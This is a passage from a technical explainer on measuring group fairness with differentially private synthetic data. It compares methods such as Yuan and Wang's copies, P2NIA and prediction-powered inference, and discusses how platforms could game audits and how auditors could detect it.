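A developer who has the training data can also get more test cases without a generator, through cross-validation. The developer trains the model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the records each time, and tests each version on the fifth left out. On Adult, cross-validating over the training and test records together would give about 100 people in each of the two smallest racial groups instead of about 20. The five versions differ slightly from the model the developer will use, but the test cases are all real people.

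## Synthetic copies of private data for outside auditors

An organisation that cannot share its group-labelled records can train a generator on them and give an auditor the generated records instead. This alone does not protect the people in the original records, because generators can memorise their training data. Researchers therefore combine generation with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Meeting this limit requires adding random noise, which can distort the gap between groups that the auditor wants to measure.

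### Differential privacy

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in that one of them contains an extra person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

Someone who sees the output can then learn little about whether a particular person was in the data, whatever else they know. The privacy budget, ε, sets the limit on how much they can learn. At ε = 0.05, one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.05. The maximum factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, which guarantees almost no privacy.

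A common way to publish a count privately is to add noise with an average size of 1/ε, where ε is the privacy budget, so a budget of 1 gives an average of one person. Anything computed from the noisy counts is just as private, so an auditor can test any number of models on a synthetic copy built from them. But each further table of counts taken from the real data uses up some of the budget. If ten tables share a budget of 1 equally, each gets 0.1, and the noise on each count averages ten people.

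### An auditor who makes a copy and deletes the original

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, propose that an auditor receive the real records, make a private copy at once and delete the originals. The auditor keeps the copy to test models, including ones that nobody has built yet. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose which tables of counts to preserve. Yuan and Wang keep every single column, plus the pairs of columns that form a tree, meaning the strongest set of links that connects all the columns without a loop.
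2. Count the real records in each table and add noise. Yuan and Wang set ε to 1 and spend half of it on the single columns and half on the pairs.
3. Fit a joint distribution to the noisy tables. Columns without a direct link are related only through the columns between them.
4. Draw artificial records from that distribution.
5. Run the model on them.
6. Compute the fairness measures.

The generator, now known as MST, won a 2018 contest run by NIST, the US standards institute. Yuan and Wang generated 100 synthetic copies each of Adult, COMPAS and a diabetes dataset of about 100,000 people, and tested five models built by users of the website Kaggle. They compared men and women on six measures and averaged the results over the 100 copies. The table gives absolute gaps and errors in percentage points. The last column gives the error of an auditor who reports zero for every measure without looking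 at any data.

| Dataset and model | Statistical parity, real data | Statistical parity, copy | Average error, six measures | Average error of reporting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 19.3 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 17.2 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 13.1 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

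The copies did less than 2 points better than reporting a gap of zero. Yuan and Wang call them a good approximation because the average error is always below 10 points, but most of the real gaps are also below 10 points. On Adult, an auditor relying on the copies would have cleared two models with real gaps of 17 and 19 points. On COMPAS, the copies also overstated small gaps. The gap in true-positive rates was 1.8 points on the real data and 8.3 on the copies.

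Noise probably did not cause the failure on Adult, because dividing half of ε = 1 among the tree's dozen or so links would add noise of roughly 25 people to each count, in a file of about 30,000. A likelier cause is that the copies preserve only associations between pairs of columns, while the models' predictions depend on many columns at once. Even so, a link between the sex and relationship columns should have preserved more of the gap, as it did when Ramineni and colleagues joined datasets through the relationship column. A mismatch between the generated rows and the models' input format may also have contributed.

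Yuan and Wang got more accurate results when they forced the tree to include a direct link between sex and the outcome. An auditor can do this for known columns, but cannot preserve a link to the decisions of a model that does not exist yet.

### P2NIA

In *P2NIA* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues include the model's decisions in the copy. The auditor tells the platform how many records it wants and which group it will study. The platform runs its model on its own labelled data, makes a privacy-preserving version of the inputs, outcomes and decisions together, and sends it once. The auditor computes the fairness measures from this version without querying the model.

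P2NIA protects users from the auditor and from anyone who steals the auditor's files. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that Yuan and Wang's method, by contrast, discloses the real records to the auditor before protecting them. However, P2NIA assumes that the platform answers honestly, so it does not protect the auditor from a manipulative one. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such platforms may impede an assessment.

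An auditor who instead invents test inputs and queries the model can run into what Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call population bias. They prove that if the test population differs from the real one by a share α of people, the measured disparity can be off by α. In their example, a model treats ordinary users the same regardless of group but judges one unusual kind of user purely by group. If the platform has no such users, the real gap is zero, but if they make up a tenth of the test set, the measured gap is 10 percentage points. The problem also arises when the test inputs are realistic. For a model trained to predict incomes in California, the real gap between men and women was 1 point, but when the researchers audited it with people from other states, the measured gap was off by about 13 points on average.

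P2NIA can make the private data in two ways. Randomised response keeps the real rows but changes some of their values. For a column with k possible values, the platform reports the true one with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1}$$

and otherwise picks another at random. For a yes-or-no column at ε = 1, p is 0.73. If 30% of a group gets a loan, about 41% will appear to. The auditor knows p, so they can undo the distortion on average:

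$$\text{estimated share} = \frac{\text{reported share} - (1-p)}{2p - 1}$$

To measure a gap, the auditor has to correct for wrong group labels as well as wrong decisions. In the loan example, with 1,000 people in each group, the gap of −30 points would appear as about −6 points. Multiplying by 4.7 restores the original gap but also raises the standard error from about 2 points to about 10.

The other way is to generate new records with MST or with AIM, a related method that chooses which tables to measure in rounds, basing each choice on earlier measurements. With both methods, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues preserve the table of group by outcome by decision, plus 12 randomly chosen pairs of columns. That table's eight counts are enough to compute all four group measures, so a platform could publish only noisy versions of them. If the whole privacy budget of ε = 1 went to those counts, each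 would be off by about one person. Artificial records let the auditor study other columns too, but they make the eight counts noisier.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested P2NIA with random forests on Adult and on 378,816 newer US census records, comparing men and women. At ε = 10, its estimates of statistical parity came close to the true value with modest samples, whereas estimates from querying the model with attributes drawn uniformly at random settled on a wrong value. The two generators also had much lower errors on equal opportunity and equalised odds, while randomised response was sometimes only about as good as the random queries. These random queries, which resemble those of Themis, are a weak baseline. P2NIA's errors grew at smaller values of ε, and on the newer census data both generators were erratic at intermediate settings.

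The main results use ε = 10, which gives very weak privacy. The paper calls this value arbitrary and gives typical values between 0.01 and about 1.1, though it notes that Apple has reported using 4 and 8. For randomised response, the level of privacy also depends on whether the budget covers one column or a whole row. At ε = 10 per column, a yes-or-no value would be wrong in about one record in 22,000, so the auditor would receive real people's rows almost unchanged. If the 14 columns of an Adult row share the budget, the value would be wrong about a third of the time. The published formula suggests that the budget applies to each column, but the mediocre results suggest that the columns share it.

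### Noise on a count of 30

The noise added to protect privacy is as large for small groups as for large ones, so it distorts small groups' results more. Noise of plus or minus 10 is a 1% error on a count of 1,000 but a 33% error on a count of 30. Suppose a model approves 30% of a group, and the noise adds 10 to the approvals and subtracts 10 from the refusals. In a group of 1,000, approvals rise from 300 to 310 and refusals fall from 700 to 690, so the approval rate becomes 31%. In a group of 30, approvals rise from 9 to 19 and refusals fall from 21 to 11, so the rate becomes 63%. Noise in the other direction would give the smaller group −1 approvals, which the software would have to replace with zero.

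Sampling error shrinks with the square root of a group's size, while the error from privacy noise shrinks in proportion to the size itself. At a 30% approval rate, with noise averaging 10 people per count, privacy noise is the larger problem in groups of fewer than about 550. With noise averaging one person, the threshold is about six. An auditor interested in small groups should therefore ask for a few well-chosen counts before asking for a synthetic copy of the whole dataset.

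Averaging over 100 copies, as Yuan and Wang did, does not remove this error, because every copy comes from the same noisy tables.

A presentation of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* lists the effect of noise on small groups as a hazard and states that differential privacy can create or amplify systemic bias. *Differential Privacy's Trade-Offs Matter for Policy Use* (Hullman and Nanayakkara, 2025) raises the same concern about assessments of equity.

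### Groups that generators copy badly

Synthetic copies can be less accurate for minorities even without privacy noise. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) copied nearly 490,000 US census records containing about ten times as many white people as Black people. For each pair of columns, they measured what percentage of the copied records would have to change for the pair's joint distribution to match the real one. The table gives the average over all pairs for a single generator trained on everyone and for separate generators trained on each group.

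| Generator and ε | White men, shared | Black men, shared | White men, separate | Black men, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, 1 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| AIM, 10 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| AIM, no noise | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| MST, 1 | 7.9 | 16.3 | 5.6 | 16.4 |
| MST, 10 | 7.6 | 16.1 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| MST, no noise | 7.6 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 6.9 |

The figures for women were similar. With a shared generator, the errors for Black men were at least twice those for white men at every setting. Chance differences in a smaller sample explain only a little of this, because the separate noise-free version of AIM reduced the error for Black men to 3.0. The shared generator seems to select links between columns that fit the majority. Separate generators avoid that, but at ε = 1 they barely reduced the error for Black men, since each one is trained on fewer people's data with the same amount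 of noise.

These errors also limit how wrong an approval rate can be. If a model used only two columns, and the copy was off by 2.9% for white men and 8.6% for Black men on that pair, the measured gap between the two groups' approval rates could be wrong by up to 11.5 points. The actual error would usually be smaller because mistakes partly cancel, but it can exceed this limit if the model uses more columns.

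In experiments with artificial populations, Andrey and colleagues found that simple generators copied one of two equally large groups less accurately because its columns depended on one another in a more complicated way. Collecting more records from that group would not fix this.

Generators can also change group sizes. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) found that, of two private generators, PrivBayes shrank the size gap between majority and minority and PATE-GAN widened it. When one class was a tenth the size of the other, PATE-GAN failed to learn an entire class. A missing class can make an approval rate impossible to compute, though a wrong group size does not by itself change the rate.

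Training a fair model on a private copy is a different task from measuring disparity with one. In *Where to Intervene*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained models on copies with ε between 0.05 and 20 but computed all the final fairness figures on real records. A side experiment, more relevant to measurement, tested fairness methods that use group-labelled records to adjust a finished model's decisions. The best two methods remained the best when those records came from a private copy. A private copy can therefore contain useful information about groups, but the experiment does not show how accurately an auditor could use it to measure a gap.

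### When the company makes the copy

Under P2NIA, the platform chooses the records, runs the model, adds the noise and knows in advance which group the auditor will study. In the loan example, with 1,000 people in each group, a bank could raise its disparate impact ratio from 0.5 to the usual threshold of 0.8 by marking 180 of group b's refused applicants (9% of all records) as approved. The copy would still satisfy differential privacy, which limits what the data reveal about people but does not require the data to be true.

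The bank could also cheat without changing a record, by making 100 copies and releasing the one that makes it look fairest. If the measured gap typically varies by 5 points from copy to copy, the best of 100 will look about 12 points better than the average. Choosing among copies this way would also weaken the privacy guarantee. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, warn that a dishonest publisher can use the noise to hide tampering, since revealing the noise would undo the privacy protection. They propose that the publisher supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the auditor that the published counts are private and reliable without disclosing the noise. Such a proof could rule out tampering with the noise, but it would not show that the bank started from its real applicants' data.

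Querying the model has a similar weakness if the platform controls the interface. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that an auditor who can query a platform only through a single interface built for audits cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold. The auditor then certifies only the interface's answers, and customers may be getting different decisions.

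Auditors can benefit from information that the platform does not control. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that changes as few of its answers as possible to appear fair, and an auditor who has private expectations about what honest answers look like. The platform risks detection because it doesn't know those expectations. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how samples can be manipulated while staying close to the original data, and which statistical tests can detect the manipulation. It describes an arms race between platforms and auditors, so passing a test does not prove that a platform is honest.

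To check a supplied copy, the auditor could compare the number and make-up of applicants with outside records, or collect decisions directly from customers. The auditor could also run the copied rows through the live model, but a mismatch would not prove that the copy was dishonestly made. P2NIA generates the decision as a column like any other and preserves only some of its links to the inputs. An honestly made copy of the loan data could therefore show approvals for low savers whom the live model would reject.

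Stronger checks require the platform to cooperate before the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists P2NIA among the schemes that do not prevent a provider from gaming an audit. It recommends that providers commit to a model before they see fresh, independent test data.

Another solution is to leave the real records with a custodian that both sides trust. Statistical agencies have used verification servers to run an analyst's calculation on both the synthetic and the confidential data and return a measure of the difference. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) builds on these servers with a protocol in which the custodian fixes the copies, the calculations and the acceptable errors before opening the confidential test records. The protocol also includes a deliberately bad copy, which has to fail. The trials tested predictive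 accuracy, not group disparity. Learned generators with default settings passed in 1 of 18 cases in the first round and in none of 12 in the second.

The custodian has to limit the number of calculations, because an analyst with enough exact answers about the same records could reconstruct them. A group fairness audit may need only one calculation, in which the custodian runs the model on the real applicants and publishes the eight counts with noise.

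## How generated test sets mislead and how to check them

An auditor who cannot get those counts has to measure the gap on generated records, so the result includes the generator's errors as well as sampling error. Generating more records reduces only the sampling error.

### More records, same error

The loan model approves exactly the applicants with high savings, who make up 60% of group a and 30% of group b. Suppose a generator has learned too little about group b and draws 20% of its records from group a's pattern. Group b's approval rate becomes 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60%, or 36%, and the statistical parity difference shrinks from −30 to −24 percentage points. The table shows the effect of generating more records, half from each group.

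| Generated records | 95% margin around −24 | Chance that the interval contains −30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | 90% |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points | almost none |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | almost none |

A tester with 100 records gets a vague interval that usually includes the truth. A tester with 100,000 gets a precise wrong answer.

If a generator draws a share λ of group b's test cases from group a's pattern, the measured gap between the groups shrinks to 1 − λ times its true size for any model that doesn't use group membership. Generators that learn mostly from the larger group are prone to this mistake. Other mistakes can make a gap look larger than it is.

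Some recent methods therefore deliberately generate fewer records. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes work that limits the size of the synthetic sample so that random noise outweighs the bias and the interval still covers the true value. In the loan example, that would mean stopping at about 100 records. But to choose the right number, a tester needs some idea of how large the bias is.

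### Why fidelity scores miss the error

Researchers usually check generated data with fidelity scores, which compare their distribution with that of real data. Ramineni and colleagues used several. One is based on the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |P(v) - Q(v)|$$

This is the share of records that would have to change for the two distributions to match. They computed it for each column, subtracted it from 1 and averaged the results, so a perfect copy scores 1. Contingency similarity does the same for pairs of columns. They also trained a classifier to tell real rows from generated ones, where 50% accuracy means it does no better than guessing.

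The faulty loan generator does well on all three measures, even though its data are missing a fifth of the gap between the groups. The overall share of people with high savings moves only from 45% to 48%, so that column scores 0.97. The pair of savings and group also scores 0.97, and even the best possible classifier would be right only 51.5% of the time when telling real records from generated ones.

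The scores look even better when b is small. If b makes up 3% of the records, a generator could remove the gap by giving b the same savings as a and still score 0.99 on the pair, and the best classifier would be right 50.5% of the time.

Errors can also cancel in the overall figures. If the generator draws 20% of each group's cases from the other group's pattern, 54% of group a and 36% of group b have high savings. The overall share is still 45%, as in the real data, but the gap is −18 points.

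Published results include similar cases. The table compares fidelity scores from Ramineni and colleagues with errors in the disparate impact ratio on the same generated data.

| Dataset and generator | Single columns | Pairs of columns | Classifier accuracy | Error for race | Error for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, joined through risk score | 0.978 | 0.952 | 60% | 0.003 | 0.079 |
| COMPAS, all columns independent | 0.979 | 0.913 | 69% | 0.211 | 0.138 |
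| Adult, joined through relationship | 0.993 | 0.983 | 59% | 0.112 | 0.006 |
| Adult, same join with hidden classes | 0.986 | 0.968 | 66% | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Adult, CTGAN | 0.935 | 0.938 | 66% | 0.003 | 0.048 |

The single-column score doesn't measure relations between columns, and on COMPAS it is slightly better for the generator that ignores them all. On Adult, ranking the three generators by their scores on pairs of columns gives the reverse of their ranking on disparate impact for race. Disparate impact for sex gives a third order, so no single score for the whole dataset could have predicted both disparate impact rankings.

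Ramineni and colleagues also checked the relation between group and outcome label using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure that is 0 for identical distributions. For race on Adult, it was 0.002 for the joined data and 0.005 for data with all columns independent. Both values are close to 0, even though the independent data contain no relation between race and income and their disparate impact ratio was off by 0.390. CTGAN had a much worse divergence, 0.132, but almost exactly the right ratio. One possible reason is that it generated the wrong number of people in each group, which raises the divergence but does not change approval rates.

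For images, the usual score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and spread of those features in the real and generated sets. One part of the score is the squared distance between the two averages. If a group supplies 1% of the images and its average is wrong by d, the overall average moves by d/100 and the squared distance by d²/10,000. Ibrahim and colleagues reported FID for their chest scans only over whole sets of 58,000 slices or more, although they were auditing groups with far fewer. Computing such a distance for each group helps, but their later X-ray generator, CompDiff, scored well on a group-level distance, and the overall underdiagnosis rate estimated from its images was still off by almost 10 points.

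*Position* (2025) gives more general reasons to doubt these scores. It tested current measures of fidelity and diversity with simple sanity checks, using pass criteria fixed in advance, and every measure failed many of the checks.

### What to check instead

The statistical parity difference depends on the distribution of features within each group, P(x | g), so that is the distribution to compare between real and generated data. In the loan example, the total variation distance between the savings distributions of real and generated members of b is 0.06, which equals the error in b's approval rate.

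Measures that use outcome labels also depend on outcomes given features and group, P(y | x, g). In the version of the example where 80% of high savers and 40% of low savers would repay, suppose a generator gets everyone's savings right but labels only 20% of b's low savers as repaying. The statistical parity difference is still correct, but the equal opportunity difference becomes −12 points instead of −29.

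When the data have many columns, a tester can't compare every combination of features in the real and generated sets. The tester can instead run the model on real and generated members of each group and compare the rates that make up the fairness measure. This checks the features that matter to that model. The tester has to repeat the comparison for any other model, because it may rely on features that the generator copied badly.

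Comparing pairs of columns within each group is a weaker substitute, because the error on pairs can fall while the data get worse in other ways. Andrey and colleagues trained a separate generator for each group. With the MST method and no privacy noise, this more than halved the error on pairs of columns for Black men. But when they trained income classifiers on the generated data and tested them on real people, the loss in AUC for Black men, compared with training on real data, doubled from 8 points to 16. They suspect that the separate generators missed information that a shared one captures better.

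### Who assigns the outcome labels

A generated borrower never repays or defaults, so a person or program has to assign the outcome. If a model similar to the one under test assigns it, the two will share mistakes, and the test will count those mistakes as correct.

Suppose a bank uses a second model to label its generated applicants, and that model also classifies high savers as good borrowers and low savers as bad ones. The equal opportunity and average odds differences then both come out as 0, however large the test set, although the true values are −29 and −25 points.

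This can happen even when the models are not copies of each other. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) examined models trained on some of a generator's records and tested on the rest. The models learned the generator's quirks, and because the test records shared those quirks, the measured performance was too high. The problem appeared as the generator began to overfit its real data. Testing on records from a different generator reduced this overestimate.

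The chest-scan audit has a milder form of the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues labeled each generated slice with the diagnosis they had requested for it. They checked these labels with a separately trained classifier, which told COVID-19 slices from normal ones with an AUC of at least 0.99. That shows the two kinds of slice are easy to tell apart, but a generator that produced only textbook cases would pass the same check, and a diagnostic model tested on its slices would look better than it is.

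Researchers increasingly use language models to label or grade data (LLM-as-a-judge). According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), these judges make systematic errors, and treating their labels as truth can bias a result, especially when they are more accurate on some cases than others. This is a danger for a fairness test if the judge is more accurate for one group. The paper corrects for these errors by including the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the calculation, separately for different kinds of output if necessary. A tester would need some human labels from each group to estimate those rates.

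A dataset can also contain fewer human labels than it appears to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of AI systems that improve themselves, had human expert scores for 15 of its 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges at length that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. Testers who publish a fairness result should be similarly open and report how many outcomes in each group came from people, records or models.

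### A checking procedure

A tester with some real labelled data can catch many of these errors before relying on a generated set.

1. **Set aside a reference set first.** Split the real data by person, not by record, and keep the reference people away from the generator, the choice between generators and the training of the tested model.
2. **Fix the decision threshold on real data.** Use the threshold that the system will use in practice, and the same one for real and generated cases.
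3. **Check the generator on groups large enough to check.** Compare features, decisions and outcomes within each group.
4. **Report each source of error separately.** A single margin hides the difference between too few generated records and a bad generator.

The reference set has to be large. The tester needs about 220 real members of b to detect the 6-point error in b's approval rate, and that many people would be enough to measure the rate directly to within 6 points. For a group with only 30 real members, the reference set cannot show whether the generator is right.

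Step 3 works around this problem. If the file has 3,000 people from group a, the tester can hide all but 30 of them, train the generator on the remaining data, and compare the people it generates for a with the 2,970 hidden ones. Repeating this with different people and different large groups shows how far off the generator tends to be when it has only 30 people from a group to learn from. This is still indirect evidence about b. A generator's error can differ widely between groups, as CTGAN's did on Adult, so the largest error is a safer guide than the average.

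In the chest-scan study, the gap between results on generated and real slices depended on the decision threshold. The diagnostic model outputs a probability of COVID-19, and probabilities above the threshold count as positive. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.047 lower on generated slices than on real ones. The gap shrank to 0.026 at a threshold of 0.24, which Ibrahim and colleagues chose using real validation data, and to 0.017 at 0.09, which they chose using the generated slices themselves. They advise against choosing the threshold on generated slices, because this adjusts it to suit the generator and hides part of the generator's error.

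For step 4, the repeated training in 3S Testing, the method from van Breugel and colleagues, supplies one of the figures. If K generators give the results A₁ to A_K, the average and the squared spread are

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(A_k - \hat{\mu})^2$$

The spread σ̂ covers only chance in training, which is one of four sources of error.

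| Source of error | How to estimate it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of generated records | standard formula for the margin | more generated records |
| Chance in training the generator | retrain from different random starts | averaging over more generators |
| Few real people to learn from | resample the real people and retrain | more real people |
| Mistakes that all the generators share | compare with hidden real people | a better generator, or a correction |

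In the loan example, the report might then give a gap of −24 points, with a margin of 0.6 points for the number of records, a spread of 2 points between generators, and errors of up to 8 points when large groups were cut down to 30 people. A reader could see that a gap of −30 points was quite possible, although the margin alone would have seemed to rule it out.

### Correcting the estimate with a small real sample

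Adding a few real records to a large generated set barely changes the measured approval rate. With 30 real members of b and 10,000 generated ones, it is still about 36%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the same problem in training, where the error from mixing real and synthetic data persists unless essentially all the synthetic data are discarded.

Real data are more useful for measuring the error and subtracting it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a bank wants to know what share of group b would repay. It has a model f that predicts repayment, N members of b whose outcomes are unknown, and a random sample of n whose true outcomes y it has found out. The estimate is

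$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i - f(x_i)\big]$$

The first term is the average prediction for the large set. The second is the average error of those predictions in the small one.

Suppose the model predicts that 61% of 10,000 people would repay. Among 200 people with known outcomes, it predicts that 126 would repay, but only 108 did, so its predictions are 9 points too high. The corrected estimate is 52%. If the model was wrong about 30 of the 200, the margin of error is 5.3 points, compared with 6.9 points using only the 200 known outcomes. Matching that 5.3-point margin without the predictions would take known outcomes for about 140 more people.

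If the model is often wrong, the second term adds more noise than the first removes. Later versions therefore multiply the predictions by a weight that can fall towards zero when the predictions are uninformative. For the equal opportunity difference, the tester makes the same correction to the share of each group who repay and to the share who both repay and get a loan, then divides the second share by the first.

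*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applies this approach to testing models with AI-assigned labels, and warns that uncorrected labels may be unreliable for measuring accuracy and fairness across groups. The closest work on group fairness is by Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*. Their method, Infairness, is for cases where everyone's group is known but few outcomes are. It fits a separate model in each group to predict the outcome from the tested system's score and other details, such as age and insurance. It then uses the predicted outcomes of a much larger set of people. If m̂ is a person's predicted chance of a positive outcome and D is the system's decision, then

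$$\widehat{\text{TPR}}_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} D_i\, \hat{m}_i}{\sum_{i \in g} \hat{m}_i}$$

The prediction model must include the system's score and decision, which takes the place of a separate correction term. Including them makes the model's errors average out in large samples, even when the model is otherwise wrong.

Gao and Gronsbell applied the method to a system that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, with known diagnoses for 872 patients and none for 28,766. The method cut the variance of the estimated gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, which makes the intervals about a quarter narrower. They found no significant gap with any of the methods they compared.

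The simulations also include an alternative method that makes stronger assumptions about the scores. When those assumptions failed, the method understated the gap, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time with 400 known outcomes. With 1,000 known outcomes, they contained it less than 40% of the time, because the additional data narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate. The same effect made 100,000 generated borrowers do worse than 100.

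Infairness assumes that the people with known outcomes are a random sample. A bank knows the outcomes only of people it approved, so it would need to adjust for that selection. It has no information about some kinds of refused applicant. The method also needs many real members of each group. If the data include only 30 people from group b, there are no others whose outcomes it could predict.

Correcting a set of entirely generated people is harder because they are not linked to anyone real. If b's approval rate is 36% among generated people and 30% in a small real sample, the measured error is 6 points. Subtracting that error from 36% just returns the small sample's 30%, so the generated people add no information.

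In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a language model write each synthetic text from one particular real text, so that real and synthetic cases tend to vary together. Their estimator measures how closely the two are related and uses the synthetic data only to that extent. In large samples, useless synthetic data therefore don't make the estimate worse.

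Byun and colleagues tested the method on four questions from social science, such as whether hedging makes online requests seem more polite, with two kinds of regression for each. It had the lowest average squared error in all eight comparisons, and with few human labels it cut that error by more than half. The model-generated data alone gave badly biased answers. The method still needs a large collection of real texts, though most can be unlabeled, and they warn that its intervals may be too narrow when labels are extremely scarce. They did not test it on gaps between groups.

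### False diversity and consent

Some critics object to generated test sets for reasons that better statistics would only partly address. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, describe the risk of "diversity-washing," in which a dataset only superficially answers criticism about who is missing from it. One of them had earlier built synthetic datasets to evaluate face recognition. When they asked a commercial face generator for people of random race, it returned equal numbers of men and women but mostly white faces. The software lacked options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

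Their other example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a set of 100,000 faces built from scans of 511 people, only 30 of them Black men. If the generator used every scan equally often, about 5,900 of the faces would be Black men. If a system failed on 10% of those faces, the margin of error would appear to be less than 1 percentage point, but for a sample of 30 people it is about 11 points. Whitney and Norman add that the software varies hair, expression and clothing even though no one knows how these are distributed among real people, and that the differences between real faces often come from culture.

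Testers can partly answer this objection by publishing the number of real people behind each group, which would have exposed the problem with FaceSynthetics immediately. The objection is also weaker when the test measures only whether a name or skin tone changes a model's output, since that does not require a realistic population. It applies fully when a company presents a generated set as proof that its system works equally well for everyone.

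The other risk is that synthetic data may hide the use of people's data without their consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data. Whitney and Norman argue that synthetic data make such deletions harder to enforce, because investigators may be unable to trace a generated record back to the people whose data produced it. Fidelity checks would not help, since even a perfect generator may have been trained on data from people who never agreed to it.

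Collecting more real data can also do harm, though. Whitney and Norman acknowledge that making disadvantaged communities more visible often hurts them, even when the purpose is to provide services. The EU's Article 4a similarly makes real records of ethnicity a last resort. But a generator trained on people's ethnicity has already used their sensitive data, so generating the test set avoids the problem only if the training data were acceptably sourced. Whitney and Norman's argument is compatible with generators trained on data that people properly consented to share, and with data made responsibly from a design instead of individual records. A join that uses published census tables raises fewer concerns of this kind than a face generator trained on photographs from the internet.
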